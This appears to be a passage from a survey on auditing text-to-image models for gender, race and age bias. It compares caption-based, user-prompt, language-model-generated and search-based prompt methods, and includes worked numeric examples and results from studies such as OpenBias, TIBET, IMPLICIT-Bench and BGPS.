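The score is 0 if all the answers are equally common and 1 if every image gets the same answer. It rises slowly at first, so a 70–30 split between men and women scores about 0.12 and a 90–10 split about 0.53. It does not show which group is more common. The program can calculate the score for each caption and average the results, or pool the images from all the captions first. As with occupations, pooling can hide captions that skew in opposite directions. Averaging by caption relies on samples of only 10 images, so even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.08 on gender by chance.

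The formula treats equal shares as the ideal for every question. Equal shares are a common standard for gender, but they make less sense for the type of bed, one of the attributes the program found. All three Stable Diffusion models it tested mostly drew double beds. The score also depends on which answers the language model happened to list. If half the people in the images are young and half are middle-aged, the severity is 0 when those are the only two answers listed, but 0.37 when "old" is also listed.

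The program's results for gender, age and race are mixed. *OpenBias* compares LLaVA's labels on images generated from COCO captions with those of FairFace, a classifier designed to judge faces evenly across groups. The two agreed on gender for 92.8% of the images and on age for 72.3%, but on race for only 55.9%. A severity score for race is therefore much less reliable than one for gender. In another test, the program audited 36 professions with simple templates. Its gender scores differed from those in earlier work by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (all one gender), which the paper describes as high agreement. The scores for housekeepers were identical, but those for cooks were 0.00 and 0.82, meaning one audit found an even split and the other found about 91% of one gender.

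The program is good at finding attributes that nobody asked about. Across the tested captions, Stable Diffusion XL was generally more skewed than versions 1.5 and 2, including on the colour of trains and the brand of laptops. All three models drew more boys than girls for captions about a child.

### What the captions leave out

The subjects an auditor checks with this method depend on which photographs the dataset's collectors chose. In a run on the original photographs and their captions, the program used COCO to ask about kites, pizza toppings, elephants and the gender of snowboarders. With Flickr30k, it asked questions about workers and artists that it did not ask with COCO. With a collection of portraits captioned by LLaVA, it asked about beards, nose piercings and hair. None of these collections is a sample of image generators' output. The program also ignores any subject that comes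 up for fewer than 30 captions, however badly the model stereotypes it.

Even when a caption is in the collection, the program may not ask the right question about it. *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that, given a caption about a person in striped socks, the program asked only about the colour of the socks. The language model's instructions include worked examples, which could steer it towards certain biases. The developers took these examples from the model's own earlier output to avoid adding human preferences, but this can't correct for anything the model tends to overlook.

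Captions can also hint at an attribute in ways that are harder to spot than the words "man" or "woman". One caption used to test the gender of children is "Toddler in a baseball cap on a wooden bench". It states no gender, but the cap may suggest a boy. The result therefore describes what the model draws for that caption, but not what it draws for toddlers in general. Comparing it with the result for a short template without the cap would help separate the two.

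Later methods build on the same idea. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) also tries to identify which words in a caption produce a bias, and *TIBET* compares the images generated from a prompt with those generated from counterfactual versions of it.

### Captions and the amplification question

Captions also matter when an auditor compares a model with its training data. In a 2023 study of bias amplification by Seshadri and colleagues, Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate gender imbalances much less when the training captions used for comparison resembled the prompts. The full results show how much of the measured amplification depends on the captions and how much on the template. The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now old, but the problem applies to any comparison between a model and its training data.

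They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four templates. For comparison, they took 500 random training images per occupation whose captions named it. A classifier labelled gender in both sets, and they kept only images with a single face and a classifier confidence of at least 90%. They left an occupation out of the average amplification if it leaned towards men in one set and women in the other.

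The captions were very different from the prompts. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender. For mechanics, captions included a gender word for 68% of the training images showing women and 30% of those showing men. Some captions with the word "president" described presidents of companies and sports organizations, while the model generated images of heads of state, often American ones.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts. In one version, they removed captions with gender words. In another, they used a language model that turns sentences into numbers to choose the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in meaning to the prompt, which raised the average similarity from 0.385 to 0.704 (the maximum is 1). A third version combined both methods. The table gives the average amplification, which is how much further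 the generated images are from an even gender split than the training images, in percentage points. The single-template columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training captions used | "photo of the face of" | "portrait photo of" | "smiling" | "at work" | Average, 1.4 | Average, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
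| Most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar and without gender words | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification on both models, but the wording of the template also mattered. All four templates in the top row use the same training images as their reference, yet amplification ranges from 10.24 to 17.57 points, a wider gap than the effect of removing captions with gender words. For attorneys, the "portrait" template produced mostly men, while "at work" produced mostly women. After matching, the remaining amplification was too small to distinguish from zero for the "face" and "smiling" templates, but not for "portrait" and "at work".

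This is some of the best evidence that rewording can change an image audit, and it qualifies the more reassuring results for close paraphrases. "A portrait photo of an attorney" is close in meaning to "a photo of the face of an attorney", but a portrait is also a genre of picture, and the word may suggest the formal photographs of senior professionals that companies put on their websites.

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, with 10 images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Much of this is unsurprising because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic". For captions with gender words, the generated gender matched the training image 98.41% of the time. Captions without gender words are a more informative test, and for these average amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but three times the overall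 average. Both averages differed significantly from zero. They are also a best case because the model was trained on these captions, and Seshadri and colleagues describe the test as a lower bound.

The experiment shows that comparing generated images with training images requires matched texts. For engineers, amplification is zero when the captions have no gender words, even though both sets of images are still unbalanced, at 40 points from an even split.

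The unmatched comparison is still useful, because if generated pictures replace web pictures, people will see fewer female engineers, whatever the reason for the gap. The matched comparison suggests that the gap comes mainly from how people write captions, not from the model's tendency to exaggerate. In their 2026 survey, Smith and colleagues still use engineers (10% women in the generated images, 25% in the training data) as their example of amplification and do not mention the correction.

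### Captions are not requests

Captions sound more natural than templates, but that doesn't make them realistic substitutes for user prompts in an audit. A caption reports the main things in an existing picture, while a prompt describes a picture the user wants, including its style. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to type anything identical to a training caption.

*Fleet* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated images, produces test images from both long descriptions and real user requests. One of the descriptions includes the sentence "The image shows a large truck driving on a concrete bridge." One of the requests is "Emma Watson as migrant mother, 1936 photo by Dorothea Lange". This request names an actress, a famous photograph and the photographer, and so almost completely specifies the subject's gender and age.

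The real requests in *Fleet* come from DiffusionDB, the best-known collection of user prompts. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) built it from messages on the public Stable Diffusion server on the chat platform Discord, where people typed a prompt and a bot replied with images. It has 1.8 million different prompts and 14 million images, along with the seeds and other settings. About 98% of the prompts are in English. Common phrases include "highly detailed" and "intricate", and many prompts name artists, celebrities or politicians. More than 65,000 of the images come from prompts that mention Donald Trump.

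Wang and colleagues warn against treating these users as typical. The images come from channels where people could try Stable Diffusion before its public release, so the users were probably AI art enthusiasts who had used other generators and may not write prompts as novices do. Many Stable Diffusion prompts are lists of comma-separated keywords, a style less common in prompts for DALL-E 2 or Midjourney. The server also banned sexual and violent content, although some got through.

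The collection is now more than four years old, and *Fleet* still treated it as a source of authentic user input in June 2026. It may be good enough for a detector, which needs varied images, but it is weaker evidence of which people today's users see when they leave an attribute unspecified.

### Demand and default

Many recorded requests also state the attribute, a problem that templates avoid. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, searched DiffusionDB for eight words, including "woman", "girl", "man" and "guy", and left out prompts that mentioned both genders. Of the remaining prompts, 67.8% asked for women and 32.2% for men. The other words in these prompts were often stereotypical. "Beautiful" and "sexy" strongly indicated a prompt about a woman, and "bearded" and "masculine" one about a man.

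These figures show what users asked for, not what the model draws by default. An audit that runs recorded prompts unchanged and counts the people in the images will mix the two. Suppose that 60% of requests on a platform specify a woman, 20% specify a man and 20% leave the gender open, and that the model draws men for 80% of the open requests. Women will appear in 64% of all images, even though the model's default leans heavily towards men. The overall figure describes the platform's output well but is misleading about the model's default.

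To measure which gender a generator depicts by default, an auditor has to remove the requests that specify gender. A search for eight words would miss "Emma Watson as migrant mother" and prompts about queens, wizards or Donald Trump, so the auditor would also need to recognize names and fictional characters. The remaining requests would come from users who didn't think gender worth mentioning. These requests may be mostly about landscapes with small figures, or about roles for which users take a gender for granted.

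Prompts from other platforms can be even more specific. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied more than 5.8 million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion, covering October 2023 to April 2024. One common pattern specifies gender and age at the start, with the tags "1 girl, 30 years, looking at viewer", and then describes lips, skin and makeup.

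*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined images posted on CivitAI. Under the site's own ratings, 41% of the images posted in January 2023 were unsuitable for work, rising to 80% by the end of 2024. In a sample of about 40,000 images from the whole period, a classifier found 6.24 female figures for every male one. The average estimated age was just under 24 for female figures and 31 for male figures. Template audits find more men than women for most occupations, but both results can be correct because people on CivitAI mainly ask for young women, while a template prompt such as "a person working as a plumber" specifies neither gender nor age.

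The content on the site reflects both user demand and the strong defaults of the modified models. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same seed and settings. The models mostly drew the women nude and often drew the men dressed for work. Because only the prompt word changed, this test is better evidence about the models than the 40 million user images, although it is small, with only ten models and one-word prompts.

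### Whose requests to count

Recorded prompts show which requests are most common, but the auditor still has to choose how to weight them. On CivitAI, between 40% and 50% of each month's submissions repeated an earlier prompt exactly, after standard cleaning of the text. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found that the 47% of users who repeated themselves in every month they were active contributed 72% of the prompts, even with duplicates removed. The 39% who never repeated a prompt contributed 3%. An average that weights every prompt equally therefore mostly describes the enthusiasts, and could differ from one that weights every user equally, which would include more of the many people who tried the site a few times.

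DiffusionDB is also limited by having only about eight images per prompt on average. An auditor could label these images without generating new ones, and they are enough to estimate an overall share across prompts, but far too few to determine what the model draws for any one prompt.

More recent collections were compiled for other purposes. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) analyses 20,840 prompts from a commercial image platform to find out where generators lack knowledge. It finds that requests are far more varied than existing benchmarks suggest, and that many are for things such as a particular video-game character. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) gathers prompts from online posts about GPT-4o's image generation. Some are requests to edit a picture or combine several, so the person in the result may come from the user's own photograph.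 Defaults for gender or race matter much less for such requests. Posts are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because people tend to post what they find impressive or funny.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) is probably the closest thing to an audit of real requests. It analyses more than 750,000 Midjourney images generated from prompts that users wrote. It uses "default images" to mean near-identical pictures that a model produces for unrelated prompts, typically when it doesn't recognize a term, rather than demographic defaults. The study shows that researchers can look for patterns in a model's output across a large set of user images, but it does not count who appears in them.

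No published audit seems to have rerun a large sample of recorded user prompts to measure how a model depicts gender, race or age when users don't specify them, so nobody knows how well the large skews found with occupation templates predict what ordinary users see. Companies that run image generators could find out from their logs, but outside auditors mostly have to use old or unrepresentative collections of prompts, or write prompts that imitate what they think people ask for.

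## Prompts written by a language model

A language model can write hundreds of scenes in a few minutes, which gives auditors more variety than a template and saves them from collecting photographs or user requests. But these prompts may differ from the ones people send, even if they read naturally. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, took 2,000 of its 4,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, because earlier benchmarks had relied mostly on handwritten prompts and on templates that language models filled in.

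Language models do several jobs in audits. Some invent scenes, as GPT-4o-mini did for Kolli and colleagues. Others turn stereotypes that people have written down into scenes that an image generator can draw. A language model can also add context to the auditor's existing prompt, or write counterfactual variants that change one detail, such as the person's culture. The less the auditor supplies, the more the result depends on the language model. A model that invents the scenes also determines what the audit is about, while one that writes variants determines only what the prompt is compared with.

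### From an instruction to a list of prompts

The auditor first tells the language model what the prompts should contain and what they should leave unspecified. For example, the instruction might be "Write 200 short descriptions of one person at work, without revealing the person's gender". Because this instruction doesn't list any jobs, the number of nurses among the 200 people depends on the language model.

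The auditor then generates more prompts than the audit needs, since some will be unusable. The language model's temperature sets how random its answers are. At 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the list is easier to reproduce, but repeating the instruction adds almost nothing new. Dai and colleagues could use a temperature of 0 for *IMPLICIT-Bench* because every request to GPT-5.4-mini contained a different stereotype.

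The next step is to remove duplicates. A program can easily delete exact copies, but "a nurse checking a chart" and "a nurse reading a patient's chart" describe nearly the same scene, and keeping both gives that scene twice the weight. Auditors can look for such pairs with an embedding model, which turns sentences into numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are.

Attribute leaks are harder to find, because a word list catches pronouns, first names and words like "waitress" but misses "a plumber with a thick beard". A useful test is to add each value of the attribute to the prompt and check whether the sentence still makes sense. Both "male" and "female" fit before "plumber" in "a plumber fixing a sink", but only "female" fits in "a plumber wiping her hands". The test finds wording that rules a group out, but not wording that only makes one group more likely, such as a pink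 toolbox. A person or another language model has to read each prompt to find those hints.

Even a few gendered words in supposedly neutral prompts can distort an audit's result. Suppose an image generator draws men in 90% of its images for neutral prompts. If one prompt in ten contains "she", none contains "he", and the generator always follows the pronoun, the measured share of men will be 81%.

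Finally, a person should read a random sample of the finished list. If a sample of 100 prompts contains no leak, the rate in the whole list could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). With a sample of 300, that limit falls to about 1%.

### ChatGPT's sentences compared with templates

Researchers used language models to write bias tests for other language models before they did so for image generators. *BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) compared sentences written by ChatGPT with handwritten templates. For each test, the researchers supplied one list of words for social groups, such as "he", and one for attributes, such as "science". They asked ChatGPT for sentences containing a word from each list, and a program kept the 62.9% that met this requirement. ChatGPT then rewrote each of these with the opposite group word to make a minimal pair. The process produced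 7,236 sentences for 17 kinds of bias.

| Property | Handwritten templates | ChatGPT's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Different tokens (mostly words) in 200 sentences | 262 | 1,103 |
| Sentences with positive sentiment | 37.8% | 61.6% |
| Average toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.131 | 0.028 |

The bias score was the percentage of pairs in which the tested model gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its counterpart. Across ten language models, ChatGPT's sentences gave scores 3.1% higher on average. The difference was larger for gender (5.5%) and for combinations of race and gender (6.3%). The strongest biases also often differed between the two sources, with a correlation of only 0.39 across the kinds of bias.

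Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that their method detects bias better. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because nobody knows the true amount of bias, and a test that overestimates it would also give higher scores. The result does show that changing the source of the sentences can change the conclusions, but it can't show why, because ChatGPT's sentences were longer, more varied and more cheerful all at once.

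The team also read about 1,500 of the sentences. In 6.9% of them, ChatGPT had used a word in the wrong sense, such as "drama" with no connection to the arts. In another 5.0%, the group and the attribute had no meaningful link. For one pair of words, it wrote a refusal instead of a sentence. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that ChatGPT changes over time, so the same request may later produce different sentences. An auditor who wants the audit to be repeatable should therefore publish the prompts as well as the instruction that produced them.

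### Variants of a prompt the auditor already has

*TIBET* (short for "Text to Image Bias Evaluation Tool") starts from any prompt, such as "a philosopher". GPT-3.5 lists ways the images might be skewed, such as by gender or culture, and writes several variants of the prompt for each. One variant might ask for a Native American philosopher. The image generator draws 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for every variant. A vision-language model then answers questions about each image, and the program turns these answers into a list of concepts, such as "man" or "serious", and counts how often each occurs.

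To compare two sets of images, the program takes the smaller and the larger count for each concept, adds up all the smaller ones, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The result is 1 if the concepts occur equally often in both sets and 0 if the sets have none in common. If the original images resemble all the variants to the same degree, the program reports no bias. If they resemble one variant much more than the others, it reports a strong bias. With K variants, similarity scores s₁ to s_K and an average of s̄,

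bias score = (1/K) Σ |s_k − s̄| / M

where M is the average deviation for a set of K similarities in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the philosopher images had high scores for culture, gender and facial expression, and most of the philosophers looked Greek.

The bias score depends on which variants the language model writes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the original images have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two variants, which gives a bias score of 0.2. If the language model had also written a third variant, with a similarity of 0.1, the score would be 0.4 for the same images. Scores for different prompts are therefore comparable only if the variants are equivalent.

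*TIBET* tested GPT-3.5's suggestions on 100 prompts, some from DiffusionDB. For each prompt, crowd workers saw ten possible biases, including GPT-3.5's suggestions and some chosen at random, and marked those that might affect the images. They agreed with 90% of GPT-3.5's suggestions. GPT-3.5 had suggested 54% of all the biases they marked, but 87% of the social ones, such as gender and age. It was evidently better at suggesting familiar social biases than incidental ones, such as programmers wearing glasses. Its true coverage is probably lower than these figures, because workers could not add biases missing from the ten.

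The workers judged which biases might occur, not whether they did. In a separate study, people rated the images, and their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the program's bias scores for social biases. This correlation is strong enough to suggest where an auditor should look first, but not to replace a direct count of who appears in the images.

### Turning recorded stereotypes into scenes

Dai and colleagues gave the language model less freedom over what to test. They started from 5,737 pairs of sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two human-written collections of stereotypes for testing language models. One pair describes "Jerome" or "Tom" as very fast and athletic, using the names to indicate race. Such sentences make poor image prompts because they often describe events or use names whose meaning is unclear.

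GPT-5.4-mini extracted a subject, two contrasting attributes and a short scene from each pair, which produced 4,705 candidates. The model then wrote three prompts for each candidate. The stereotype prompt names the attribute that fits the stereotype, the anti-stereotype prompt names the other attribute, and the neutral prompt names neither. In one example, the subject was being fast and athletic, and the attributes were a Black person and a White person. The neutral prompt was "A person sprinting on a track field", and the other two added "Black" or "White" before "person".

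The neutral prompts average fewer than nine words, and many describe clear, ordinary scenes. Others are impossible to draw, such as "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order". Many stereotypes that people can express in a sentence also seem hard to show in a picture. In a test with 300 candidates on Stable Diffusion 3, the requested contrast appeared in only about 20% of cases, whether GPT-5.4-mini first extracted the subject and attributes or wrote the prompts directly from the sentences.

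To find those that do, Dai and colleagues had Qwen-Image draw every prompt with three seeds. Two vision-language models scored each image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. If n, s and a are the scores of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype images, then

lean = |n − a| − |n − s|

A positive lean means the neutral image is closer to the stereotype image than to its opposite. For example, if the neutral image scores 4, the stereotype image 5 and the opposite image 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. The team kept a candidate if either judge gave it a positive average lean over the three seeds, which left 1,831 sets of three prompts.

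Twelve student volunteers from the team's research group then checked 100 of these sets. When asked whether the association was a real stereotype in society, they answered yes 75.9% of the time, no 7.3%, and were otherwise unsure. They also scored the images without seeing the prompts, giving the stereotype images an average of 3.78, the neutral images 3.17 and the anti-stereotype images 1.60. Like the judges, they rated the neutral images much closer to the stereotype images than to the anti-stereotype ones. Their scores agreed fairly well with those of the two judges (correlations of 0.76 and 0.78).

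### How neutral the neutral prompts were

The volunteers checked the stereotypes and the images. Four language models, rather than the volunteers, checked whether the neutral prompts were neutral. When given all three prompts for a scene together, the models identified the neutral one in 78% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When given one prompt at a time, they classified 74% to 89% of the neutral prompts as neutral.

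These figures don't show that the neutral prompts are free of cues. The neutral prompt is the only one of the three that doesn't name an attribute, so it is easy to identify even if its scene hints at one. In a stricter check, GPT-5.6 read the neutral prompts for 300 of the 4,705 candidates and looked for any cue that pointed to one side. It found none in 37% of them, compared with 98% of plain templates about the same subjects ("a photo of" followed by the subject).

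Some of the hints are easy to see. The neutral prompt for comparing people with and without autism is "A person at a birthday party playing with balloons and toy cars". In the one for Italians and Americans, the person stands near a bowl of spaghetti. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a second scene for each of the 300 subjects, and 75% of those had no hint. Since the same model wrote both scenes, most of the hints in the original ones probably come from the source sentences, whose setting the model had to preserve.

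Some hints are necessary, since an auditor who wants to know whether a model associates sprinting with Black people has to ask for a sprinter. But other details in the prompt can affect the image too. For "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path", the volunteers gave the neutral image an average of 4.25 out of 5 for a racial stereotype, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the resort and the service role. This result applies to the whole scene and is weak evidence of how the model draws people in golf carts elsewhere.

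The team tested this directly by comparing scenes with templates for the 246 subjects that a generator could draw on their own. On Stable Diffusion 3, the judge could identify one of the two attributes in 33.3% of images from the original scenes, 24.5% from the templates and 19.6% from the second scenes. The direction of the lean also often changed. The average squared difference between a subject's lean in the original scene and in the template was 0.198, about twice the 0.095 obtained by shuffling the labels. Cues in the original scenes explain only part of this difference, because it was still 0.167 among the 86 subjects whose original scene had no cue, compared with 0.097 after shuffling.

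This is strong evidence that an auditor can't use a template to predict how a model will draw the same subject in a scene. Audits that use one scene per subject may also be unreliable, because two scenes by the same writer gave quite different results.

### What the selected prompts found

On the 1,831 selected scenes, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of the neutral images and its opposite in 5%. The second judge put the figures at 37.0% and 3.5%, so both judges found the stereotype about ten times as often as the opposite. The team selected the scenes using Qwen-Image itself, so these percentages are not general rates.

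With only three seeds per prompt, some scenes will also pass the selection by luck, and their lean will shrink when the model draws them again. Dai and colleagues drew new images for 300 kept scenes and 300 rejected ones. With the new seeds, 61.2% of the kept scenes leaned toward the stereotype, compared with 86.6% of the same scenes when the same judge scored the original images. Among the rejected scenes, 8.7% leaned that way with the new seeds. The defaults are therefore mostly real, but the original images exaggerate them.

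On the fresh seeds, roughly 29% of all 4,705 candidate scenes lean toward the stereotype. This estimate weights the rates for kept and rejected scenes (61.2% and 8.7%) by the number of scenes in each group. It is a share of scenes, not of images, so it isn't directly comparable to the 52%. It also isn't a rate for prompts in general, because every candidate began as a stereotype that somebody had written down.

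Other image generators, which played no part in the selection, also produced stereotypical images for the neutral prompts. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Qwen-Image 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 3.16. Nano Banana 2's low score is hard to interpret because it returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, including 44.0% of those about race. One of the prompts it refused was "Brahmin people in a general social perception", which is so vague that it is unclear what a good image would show.

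Having three versions of every scene let the team test something that neutral prompts alone cannot, which is whether users can override the default by asking. Qwen-Image drew the requested attribute for 72.0% of the stereotype prompts and 48.1% of the anti-stereotype prompts. The gap depended on the strength of the default:

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request still gives the stereotype |
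|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and also every time it was asked for "a woman mover". Stable Diffusion 3 did worse. When all three of its images for a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, only 37.8% of anti-stereotype requests succeeded, and 47.6% still produced the stereotype.

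The low success rates in the first row of the table probably mean that many of those attributes are hard to draw or recognize, not that the model is free of bias. The same problem affects whole categories. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral images, and explicit requests for the two sides of a contrast rarely both succeeded. Dai and colleagues treat the 151 scenes in these categories separately, because a low rate of stereotypes there may only mean that the attribute isn't visible.

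### The language model's own habits

A language model tends to return to the same few ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Using several language models to write the prompts may therefore add less variety than an auditor would expect.

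Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so even answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7. But pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. An auditor who removes duplicates by discarding everything above 0.7 will lose many scenes that are really different.

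Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

Language models also reuse the same words in a creativity test that asks for unrelated ones. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models each took an average of 25.5% of their words from their ten most common. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models and found similarly uniform output across 13 languages, so writing the instruction in another language is unlikely to solve the problem.

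None of these experiments used prompts for image generators, but an auditor can easily check a list for the same problem. If p(x) is the share of prompts about subject x, then

effective number of subjects = exp(−Σ p(x) ln p(x))

Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula to count metaphors. Suppose a list of prompts covers ten occupations, with 55% of the prompts about one occupation and 5% about each of the others. The effective number is about 5.3, so the list has roughly as much variety as a list split evenly among five occupations.

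Asking for originality helps only a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid clichés or to think of an unusual answer, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest instructions. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. Changing the subject of the request seems more promising. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found them repetitive for common topics, but almost as varied as human poems for rare or unusual requests. An auditor can therefore put a different occupation, place or recorded stereotype into each request, instead of asking 500 times for "a person at work".

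Language models also tend to describe some groups more than others. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories about 106 occupations and found that women were more than 80% of the characters for 35 occupations, while men were more than 80% for only five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics and found that language models over-represented women, Hispanic people and Asian people, and under-represented White and Black people. But the imbalance varies between studies. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gap of only about 2% between women and men, though gaps involving ethnicity were above 10%.

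In these studies the language model could choose the person's gender, whereas auditors instruct it to leave gender out. The results therefore don't show how often gender would still appear in audit prompts, but they suggest which gender may appear more often when it does. Since image generators produce mostly men for most occupations, a language model that adds women's names or pronouns would hide part of the default that auditors want to measure.

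Descriptive words can change the result without revealing anything about the person, as "respected" did in the earlier test with a hospital doctor. A language model that often writes about respected doctors and dedicated teachers would add such words throughout the list. ChatGPT's sentences in *BiasTestGPT* had a positive tone, which suggests that this could happen, although newer models may write differently.

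### Separating subjects from wording

When templates and a language model's prompts give different results, the cause may be the subjects, the wording or both. The cause can be unclear even for a single prompt. In the experiments by Plitsis and colleagues, a prompt about a makeup artist "applying foundation to a model's face" produced only women, which could be due to the job, the added description or both.

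An auditor can separate the effect of the language model's choice of subjects from the effect of its wording by putting its subjects into the template. In an invented example, half of the template prompts are about engineers and half about nurses, while 70% of the language model's prompts are about engineers and 30% about nurses. The language model's wording also makes the image generator draw slightly more men for both jobs than the template's wording does.

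| Prompts | Engineers (share of prompts) | Engineers drawn as men | Nurses (share of prompts) | Nurses drawn as men | Men overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Template with the language model's mix of subjects | 70% | 90% | 30% | 10% | 66% |
| Language model's prompts | 70% | 95% | 30% | 15% | 71% |

Of the 21-percentage-point difference, 16 points come from changing the mix of subjects while keeping the template (from 50% to 66%), and the other 5 come from changing the wording (from 66% to 71%).

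In general, let w(x) be the share of prompts about subject x and b(x) the share of men in the images for it. With T for the template and L for the language model,

difference = Σ [w_L(x) − w_T(x)] · b_T(x) + Σ w_L(x) · [b_L(x) − b_T(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the subjects and the second is the effect of the wording. In this example the order of the two steps doesn't matter, because the wording adds 5 points for both jobs. If the wording instead raised the share of men among nurses from 10% to 30%, the total difference would be 25.5 points. The wording would account for 9.5 of those points if the subjects were changed first and 12.5 if the wording were changed first. An auditor can report both figures or their average.

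If both lists contain the same subjects, the calculation needs no new images. If the language model introduces subjects that the template list lacks, such as beekeepers, the auditor also has to generate template images for those subjects.

An auditor can correct an unwanted mix of subjects by reweighting them, for example by counting engineers and nurses equally. Reweighting by subject doesn't remove the effect of the wording. To find out which words matter, the auditor has to go back to minimal pairs and remove the language model's additions one at a time.

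## Automated search for prompts that expose bias

In an automated search, a program tries many candidate prompts on an image generator, measures the skew in the resulting pictures, and builds on the prompts with the strongest skew. A language model that writes prompts from an instruction alone doesn't get this feedback. It can draw on familiar stereotypes, such as male mechanics, but it can't identify which descriptions skew a particular generator.

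Plitsis and colleagues presented Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It automatically searches for prompts that don't state a person's gender or race but still produce images of mostly one group. *MineTheGap* uses a different method and can search for a lack of variety of any kind.

### How BGPS builds a prompt

BGPS starts from an unfinished sentence, such as "A photo of a person working as a", and a target group, such as men. A language model, Mistral 7B, has instructions to write one sentence without mentioning gender or using gendered pronouns. The program then adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

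1. Mistral proposes likely next tokens, which gives 100 candidate sentences.
2. The image generator processes each candidate with ten different noise patterns, but only far enough to produce activations, the numbers its middle layer computes on the way to an image. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the finished image would show a man.
3. The program combines this estimate with the probability that Mistral assigns to the sentence.
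4. It keeps the ten candidates with the best combined scores and repeats the process until the sentences end or reach 20 tokens.

This procedure, known as beam search, keeps several candidates because the best sentence may not look best after its first few words. Some random choices, especially of the first token, ensure that repeated runs give different prompts.

The combined score is

score = log P(prompt) + λ · log(average probability of the target group)

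The average covers the ten noise patterns, so a prompt can't score well because of one lucky pattern. The number λ (lambda) sets how much unusual wording the search accepts in exchange for a stronger skew. At λ = 0, the classifier has no influence. At λ = 10, raising the estimated probability of a man from 80% to 90% offsets a sentence being about three times less probable. At λ = 100, the same increase offsets a sentence being about 130,000 times less probable.

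The log P(prompt) term is what keeps the prompts readable. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, developed the method that BGPS adapts, which looks for a prompt that would recreate a given image. For an image I and a text T, Bayes' theorem gives

P(I | T) = P(I) · P(T | I) / P(T)

P(I) is the same for every text, so a search that maximizes only P(I | T), the probability of the image given the text, favours strange texts, which have a small P(T). Kim and colleagues therefore multiply P(I | T) by P(T), which they get from a language model. BGPS also uses P(T) but replaces the match to an image with the probability of a group.

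For comparison, Plitsis and colleagues adapted PEZ, a method introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023). PEZ represents a few extra tokens as lists of numbers and calculates which small changes to them would most increase the classifier's estimate. In each round, it finds the real tokens closest to those numbers. No language model checks the result, and one of the prompts contained "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". Between 93% and 100% of the PEZ prompts for men or women revealed the gender, so they show little about a model's defaults.

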